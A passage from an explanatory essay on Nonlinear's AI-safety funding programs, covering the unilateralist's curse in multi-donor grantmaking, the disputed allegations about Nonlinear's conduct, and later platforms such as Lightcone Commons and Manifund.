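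Another reader worried about the time donors would spend reading. If 50 donors each spend 20 minutes on one application, that comes to nearly 17 hours. The same reader feared a bystander effect, in which each donor leaves a good project for the others to fund. Filtering by interest reduces the reading but doesn't stop donors from waiting for each other to fund a project.

### The risk of funding harmful projects

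Claire Zabel, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, raised the more serious objection. In her experience, a substantial fraction of the longtermist projects that funders rejected seemed likely to do more harm than good. If the applicants ask enough funders, one will eventually say yes. This is another instance of the unilateralist's curse, since one donor can fund a project alone.

Suppose 30 donors judge a project independently and each has a 5% chance of funding it. The chance that all 30 decline is 0.95 to the 30th power, or about 21%, so the project has a 79% chance of getting funding from at least one donor. With 50 donors, that chance rises to 92%. This is an excellent reason to have the Network for good projects that most people undervalue, but a harmful project that appeals to one donor in 20 has the same chance of being funded.

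Donors are presumably less likely to fund harmful projects than good ones, but adding donors makes that advantage smaller. If each donor has a 5% chance of funding a good project and a 1% chance of funding a harmful one, a single donor is five times as likely to fund the good one. With 30 donors, the good project has a 79% chance of getting money from at least one of them and the harmful project has a 26% chance, so the good project is only three times as likely to be funded. Requiring two donors to agree, which the Network did not do, would change these chances to about 45% and 4%.

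The calculation assumes that donors decide independently, which they had not fully done in the Emergency Fund, where donors shared their vetting and some left the decision to Nonlinear. If all 30 follow one person's advice, the chance of a yes falls from 79% back to 5%, the same as with a single donor. A good warning can then stop everyone from funding a harmful project, but an unfair one can just as easily stop them from funding a good one. Woods praised the value of "uncorrelated minds" but also wanted donors to discuss applications, which could make their decisions less independent.

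Woods gave four reasons on the EA Forum for being less worried about harmful projects. The first was that the donors were giving anyway, and the Network just offered them more and better options. This is true of donors who would have picked projects on their own. But Nonlinear had started the Network because many donors couldn't find projects, and some of them might otherwise have given to the Long-Term Future Fund, whose staff would have screened the applications.

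Her second reason was that funding is only one step, and that a bad idea would get "ripped to shreds on the Forum". One commenter on the Facebook transcript thought small projects were unlikely to get that much attention, and that many of them together could do damage. Criticism may also come too late if the donor has already paid.

Third, Woods noted that the Long-Term Future Fund's staff could also miss dangers. Last, she was far more worried about the "bureaucrat's curse", by which she seems to have meant cautious gatekeepers stopping good projects. Drew Spartz made a similar argument elsewhere, saying that people who expect AI to cause extinction should accept more risk, just as a dying patient has little to lose from an experimental drug. The comparison works only if things can hardly get worse. A commenter who favored caution thought that careful work on safety standards was going well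 and that clumsy campaigns could spoil it.

In her reply to Zabel, Woods added that Nonlinear would probably set up channels where donors could discuss applicants. A donor who saw that many others thought a project was harmful might hold back, whereas donors acting separately had little idea what others thought. Woods believed this might even reduce the unilateralist's curse. She also pointed out that a warning could be a false alarm, and thought that if you asked 100 informed EA members about a project, you would rarely find more than half who considered it harmful.

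The channels depended on people being willing to criticize applicants, and there are good reasons to keep quiet. One commenter explained that grantmakers usually stop reading once a project clearly falls below their standard, so they may never work out whether it is harmful or just weak. To warn others, they would have to keep investigating a proposal they had already rejected, write up their reasons, and risk making an enemy of the applicant.

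The commenter suggested showing each application to three randomly chosen donors first, and withholding it if all three thought it harmful. The panel would stop about half of the projects that 80% of donors considered harmful, but only 3% of those that 30% considered harmful. Another proposal was for a trusted third party to record who had rejected each application, so that a cautious donor could ask to speak to those people. Nonlinear doesn't seem to have adopted either idea.

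Others in the Facebook exchange distrusted the objection. Larissa had come to see warnings about other people's harmful projects as an argument for leaving decisions to a small group without a strong enough record. Kerry wanted to tell donors about the risk and trust them to decide. Nonlinear did roughly what Kerry wanted, a large change from its 2021 plan, in which Spartz had proposed that Nonlinear vet each idea itself before acting on it.

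### Later rounds

Woods later gave a talk about the Network at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies. The summary on Foresight's events page calls the first round successful but gives no figures. It also mistakenly calls the Network a Foresight initiative.

According to the summary, Woods planned future rounds with matching and quadratic funding. In ordinary matching, a sponsor might add a dollar for every dollar donors give. Quadratic funding gives more weight to the number of donors. The organizer takes the square root of each donation to a project, adds up the roots, and squares the result. A matching pool pays the difference between that amount and what the donors gave.

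If nine people give a project $100 each, the square root of each gift is 10, and the nine roots add up to 90. The project gets 90 squared, or $8,100, of which $7,200 comes from the pool. If one person gives another project $900, squaring the square root gives 900 again, so the pool adds nothing. Ordinary matching would have paid $900 to each project. If the pool is too small, the organizer can scale down all the payments.

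This would have suited the Network fairly well. A lone enthusiast could still fund a harmful project, but wouldn't attract any of the matching money. But one person with $900 could pretend to be nine donors, so the organizer has to know who everyone is. That would be easier with 50 donors who had applied to join than with the general public. There is no sign that either kind of round took place.

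It is also unclear how much money the ordinary rounds moved, since no total has turned up for any of them. Drew Spartz said he was working on a more complete list of the projects Nonlinear had funded and incubated, but that list hasn't turned up either. Nonlinear's only public estimate of what sharing applications achieved is for the Emergency Fund. Unlike donors in an ordinary round, those donors were responding to a crisis and knew that many of the applicants had already convinced one funder.

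The Network was still taking applications on March 25, 2024, when *Funding opportunity for personal/professional development for those working in AI safety* (atury and Billingsley, 2024) invited people to apply by March 29 for coaching, therapy, tutors, books, workshops or software. The Support Fund had offered this kind of help to anyone who met its conditions, but applicants to the Network had to persuade a donor. Someone who wanted therapy might have to explain why to dozens of strangers.

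## The dispute over Nonlinear's conduct and the closing of the programs, 2022 to 2026

Applicants had to trust Nonlinear with their applications before any donor read them. Some people in EA had been warning against that since the Emergency Fund opened.

### The first allegations

About four hours after Woods and colleagues announced the fund in November 2022, an anonymous commenter accused Woods and Emerson Spartz of mistreating employees and interns and not giving some of them the promised pay and mentoring. The comment scored 171 points, nearly as many as the announcement's 192. The commenter gave no specifics, having heard everything in confidence and not knowing whether the stories were exaggerated.

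Woods denied the accusations. She said Nonlinear had bank records and recorded interviews that would disprove the claims about pay, and offered to discuss them with the Centre for Effective Altruism. She also said one unhappy former employee had spread the stories so widely that people who heard them secondhand might imagine many more. An intern there at the time wrote that Drew Spartz treated interns as equals, and a colleague from an earlier charity called Woods a good and ethical leader.

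The anonymous writer later added in a note that the comment was gossip "without hard substantiating evidence" but still basically accurate. The writer wouldn't have applied to Nonlinear, but thought it was fine for others to consider it. That was probably sensible advice for someone who needed a few thousand dollars that week, because a bad employer can still pay out a grant on time.

The Network required more trust in Nonlinear than a single payment did. When Nonlinear announced it on LessWrong in April 2023, one reader liked the idea but did not want Nonlinear to run it, citing the forum discussion and harsh reviews of Emerson Spartz's former company. Nonlinear replied that the worst reviews were written after Spartz had left. It added that the EA Forum's moderators had banned two users for running about eight fake accounts, which might have made the complaints look more common than they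 were. The reader then softened the criticism but did not withdraw it.

Nonlinear also argued that its reputation shouldn't matter, because it made no funding decisions and only introduced applicants to donors. The reader who had asked for a tool that anyone could inspect hoped to apply, but wasn't satisfied with promises, because a dishonest organization would make the same ones. Nonlinear doesn't seem to have replied to that request.

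### What a go-between controls

Nonlinear planned to show donors the applications that matched their interests, so it had to decide what each application was about. Suppose a project teaches students to do interpretability research. It might reach 20 donors if labeled "interpretability" but only five if labeled "training". If each donor has a 5% chance of funding it, the second label would lower the chance that at least one does from 64% to 23%, whether a tired intern chose it by mistake or someone with a grudge chose it on purpose.

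A donor with $50,000 might spend it all on the first good applications and have nothing left for a better one that arrives two weeks later. A go-between can also recommend projects, and some Emergency Fund donors had simply followed Nonlinear's advice. Applicants waiting for money have a reason not to criticize the organization circulating their applications.

Nonlinear could have addressed part of the concern by showing applicants how many donors had opened their applications, and when. But nobody seems to have presented a case in which Nonlinear hid or misdirected an application.

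### Pace's investigation

In *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, Ben Pace (2023) made much more detailed accusations about how Nonlinear treated its staff. He had managed the Lightcone Offices, a workspace for people in EA and AI safety, and began asking questions after Woods and Drew Spartz applied to visit. He reported spending 100 to 200 hours on the investigation and interviewing 10 to 15 people. He concluded that two employees who had lived and traveled with the founders had "quite horrendous experiences", including very low pay, isolation and fear of retaliation if they spoke out. He recommended that professional communities exclude Nonlinear.

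Pace warned that much of his information came from a search for negative information. He advised readers to consider how bad they would expect the results to be, and to change their opinion only to the extent that his findings were better or worse. His advice is reasonable in principle, but few readers know what 100 hours of looking for complaints would turn up about an ordinary small charity.

In the short passage that mattered most to donors, Pace said he thought there was more than a 20% chance that Nonlinear would spend a grant on something other than what it had told him, "including for regranting". He also said he would worry about any project that relied on Nonlinear's accounting, and suggested that past funders ask for receipts. He gave little evidence for this, and said he was passing on his impressions because he hadn't found time to write more. He was less critical of the pay than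 the anonymous commenter had been. He thought it was very low, but that Nonlinear had mostly paid what it promised.

Donors who found applicants through the Network could presumably pay them directly, so the risk Pace described applied mainly to money that passed through Nonlinear, as Emergency Fund money had.

### Nonlinear's reply

Nonlinear published its reply on December 12, 2023, three months after Pace's post, with an appendix of more than 200 pages. Nonlinear said that the complaints came from two of its 21 employees and were almost entirely false, misleading or exaggerated. It also said that Pace had not spoken to anyone who had worked there since those two left. It said that, to the best of its knowledge, it had done everything "legally and practically required" for its financial accounts. Donors could ask for receipts.

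One disagreement was about grant money. Pace reported that an employee had expected to control $100,000 from FTX for a new project, and quit after learning that the money would stay in Nonlinear's account. Nonlinear said the budget was about $240,000 and that it had described the employee in writing as the manager of a Nonlinear project, never as a grant recipient. Nonlinear called the project the Productivity Fund. It was probably the Support Fund, which paid for "productivity grants", and $240,000 is close to the $250,000 grant listed from the Future Fund. A short signed agreement at the start might have prevented the argument.

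It is still unclear how many people went through Nonlinear's incubator. Pace wrote that only one person had. Nonlinear replied that there had been six others, but Woods later told Ozy Brennan that the total was five.

Nonlinear also published personal information about the two former employees, which it said was needed to explain why they had felt mistreated. It argued that Pace had left it no choice by refusing to look at its evidence. Even so, people who read the reply might reasonably have hesitated to tell Nonlinear why they needed therapy.

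Nonlinear said it would no longer live with employees, who would all work remotely. It said it had also stopped paying employees $1,000 a month plus their living and travel costs.

### Criticism of the investigation

A week after the reply, TracingWoodgrains (2023) argued in *Effective Aspersions* that Pace had published too soon. TracingWoodgrains, a writer from outside EA, had not heard of Pace or Nonlinear until that month. By this account, Pace told Nonlinear about the planned post less than a week before it appeared, and his three-hour conversation with the founders took place about 60 hours before publication. The founders asked for another week to collect evidence. Pace and his colleague Oliver Habryka refused, and Nonlinear eventually threatened to sue.

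Spencer Greenberg, one of Nonlinear's first advisers, saw a draft the day before publication and warned that it contained errors. Pace corrected some of them. Two hours before the deadline, Greenberg sent messages that contradicted another claim, and Lightcone decided it was too late to change the post.

Habryka defended the decision. He saw the threat to sue as an attempt at intimidation, and thought Lightcone could never have published anything if it had to meet the standard TracingWoodgrains wanted. He and TracingWoodgrains then wrote an anonymized version of the case for experienced journalists to judge. Katie Herzog would have delayed publication. Helen Lewis warned against promising sources a publication date, because an investigation "isn't done until it's done". Jesse Singal thought the choice depended on the group's evidence, and would have pressed for specifics quickly. Herzog and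 Singal were TracingWoodgrains's bosses, but none of the three journalists knew which dispute the question was about.

In a comment on TracingWoodgrains's post, Jeff Kaufman agreed that Pace should have waited, and thought even people who believed Nonlinear's founders were horrible should agree. A post that opened with airtight accusations would have been more convincing. Kaufman suggested that investigators first ask the accused for evidence on the claims that look most clearly wrong, and agree with them on a deadline. If the accused can't produce good evidence within a few days, the investigator can assume they are bluffing. This would have protected Nonlinear from the worst errors without letting it delay the post indefinitely.

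TracingWoodgrains called for Lightcone to declare a "mistrial", probably by retracting the post and apologizing, but still thought Nonlinear was "probably" at fault in some of its dealings.

### The forums' own audio and the end of the Library

Nonlinear doesn't appear to have blamed the dispute for the closing of any program, and it gave a different reason for ending the Library.

That reason was that the forums had started their own podcasts. In the one-minute final episode of The Nonlinear Library, on September 26, 2024, Nonlinear said that further episodes would have no "counterfactual impact", meaning that continuing would make no difference. It told listeners to search for "EA Forum" or "LessWrong" in their podcast apps and subscribe to the official channels.

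The EA Forum had begun testing computer narration of all new posts in 2023, with the company Type III Audio. Readers could play a recording on the post's page or subscribe to one of two podcast feeds. One carried posts with more than 30 points, and the other carried posts with more than 125, as well as posts picked by the Forum's staff, most of which a human narrator read. The company thought most subscribers to the larger feed didn't want its roughly four episodes a day, so it moved them to the smaller one unless they chose otherwise. This dealt with the complaint that the Library released too many episodes.

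The new narration also announced headings and images, skipped long web addresses, and handled technical terms better. Episode descriptions linked to the original posts, as the Library's listeners had wanted. Type III Audio described the project as "Nonlinear Library 2.0" and thanked Woods and her team for their advice.

Nonlinear's reasoning was sound for the EA Forum. The Library had taken posts with at least 25 points, so the official feeds missed only those with 25 to 30. By the same reasoning, many of the Library's later episodes had made little difference, because the two services had overlapped for at least a year. But the Library may have led to the official audio starting sooner by showing that people would listen to a synthetic voice, which could have been more valuable than the last year of episodes.

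The Library kept publishing almost until it closed, without anyone judging which recordings were worth hearing. Four days before closing, it released a nearly three-hour recording of the voice reading a catalog of strange text fragments from the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model.

### The end of the Network and Superlinear

The Network and Superlinear ended with less notice. *Funding* (2026), a directory on AISafety.com updated on March 19, 2026, dates the Network's last round to 2024 and lists both programs as not accepting applications. Nonlinear doesn't seem to have explained why either stopped.

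The listing is stronger evidence that the Network closed than that Superlinear did. The directory gives a last round for the Network and describes its donors' work in the past tense, but it only marks Superlinear as not accepting applications. Many active funders in the directory don't accept applications either, because they are between rounds or look for projects themselves.

Other attempts to simplify fundraising had also stopped. *Funding* lists GiveWiki, another "one-stop shop" for AI safety applications, as no longer active. Lightspeed Grants gave away $8 million in 2023 and has been inactive since. So it wasn't unusual for a program like the Network to last only a year or two.

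### The advocacy grants of 2025

By August 2025 Nonlinear was offering its own grants for raising awareness of the risk that AI could cause human extinction or suffering on a vast scale, or for campaigning to pause AI development until it is safe. *Funding* lists the program as "Nonlinear AI Safety Advocacy Grants". The announcement invited applications every four months, with a deadline of August 25.

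Nonlinear wanted applicants who already had an audience. Video makers and social media writers had to show views or shares, and protest organizers had to show turnout or news coverage. It preferred people who worked fast and often, and ruled out "slow-burn projects". Larger grants would go to people with stronger records.

This was a large change from the Network, where donors decided what to fund and a student with no track record could apply. Nonlinear now chose the grantees itself, though it could do so by counting views rather than judging technical research.

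Views are a poor measure of influence, however. A $5,000 video with 500,000 views costs one cent per view, and another at the same price with 500 views costs $10 per view, but the second could easily do more good if its viewers are legislators' staff. A popular video can also spread a bad argument to more people.

One reader worried that publicity about extreme suffering could make it more likely, for example by giving people the idea of threatening to cause it. Someone replied that it's hard to prevent a danger nobody knows about. Several more comments didn't settle the matter, but both sides accepted that some details are better left out of public campaigns.

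The announcement didn't include the budget, and no list of grantees has turned up. The program was not accepting applications in March 2026. With a round every four months, that could have been a gap between deadlines, so it is unclear whether the program has ended.

### Lightcone Commons

The closest successor to the Network comes from the organization that had investigated Nonlinear. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) announced a platform where applicants can reach many funders with one application, with a round planned every three months. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The funders included Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund.

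Funders see every application and nearly all the evaluations before they commit any money. They can choose projects themselves or follow evaluators, who rank projects in the order they would fund them. When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to the total each is giving away. Suppose a funder giving away $3 million would put up to $100,000 into a project, and a funder giving away $1 million would put in up to $150,000. The first pays $75,000 of the first $100,000, and the second pays the other $25,000 and all of the next $50,000. This should reduce the bystander effect that a reader had feared in the Network, because a funder can see what happens to a project if everyone else holds back.

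The platform charges 3% on top of each grant, and evaluators get another 2% of the money they direct. Together these fees come to $7,500 on a $150,000 grant, though the largest funders pay lower rates. Paying evaluators should produce more careful reviews than the Network got from volunteers, but it rewards them for recommending projects. An evaluator who spends a week finding out that a project is dangerous earns nothing from that project, although the work might persuade funders to trust the evaluator's other choices.

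Funders and evaluators cannot block each other's grants, so the unilateralist's curse remains. But a lone enthusiast will probably have read the objections first, which the Network never guaranteed. Habryka also kept the right to refuse to send a grant through Lightcone's legal entities, but funders can pay the recipient directly.

Commons also provides for emergencies by letting a funder give someone a budget for immediate grants. If that person pays a project $10,000 now, the first $10,000 the project wins in the next round goes back into the budget. The payment is in effect a bridge grant, repaid if the larger funders agree with it.

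Access is still controlled. Habryka asked each new funder to book a call with him, mainly to agree on how to treat applicants' information, and looked for people with a substantial chance of giving at least $50,000 in the round. That threshold excludes the $5,000 donors Woods had hoped to involve. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, an evaluator for the first round called it a "neutral platform". Evaluators earn money from the platform, so rejected applicants' opinions will be a better test of its neutrality. Recommendations were due by October 22, 2026, but no public list of the first round's grants has turned up.

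### Manifund and the public alternative

Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, comes closer to the open tool that the LessWrong reader wanted. Projects appear on a public website, where anyone can see who has funded them. Some of the money comes from regrantors, who each have a separate budget. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants by 22 regrantors since the program began, worth $5.1 million. In the cycle from spring 2025 to spring 2026, they made 146 grants totaling $2.0 million and averaging about $14,000.

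The grants vary widely in size. Neel Nanda asked Forethought, a research group, to apply and gave it $200,000, while another regrantor gave $50 to a sleep experiment. Ryan Kidd paid $500 for someone's emergency travel to a conference.

Regrantors often publish their reasons, which can reveal conflicts of interest. Lauren Mangla, who gave $50,000 to Lightcone, disclosed having worked with it on new projects. But a public page is a bad place to ask for therapy, and some people would rather show their application privately to 50 strangers than publish it.

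Grantmaking.ai, which works with Manifund, tried another way of getting projects checked. In its $1 million round in the summer of 2026, it published most of each application and set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away. A commenter could earn a share by explaining why a project was a bad idea, which Commons' 2% fee doesn't reward.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is much larger than all of these. It gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give $1 billion in 2026. Estimates for 2026 are $20 million for Commons, $6 million for Manifund as a whole and $3 million for the Long-Term Future Fund. The Emergency Fund and its donors had paid out about $500,000.
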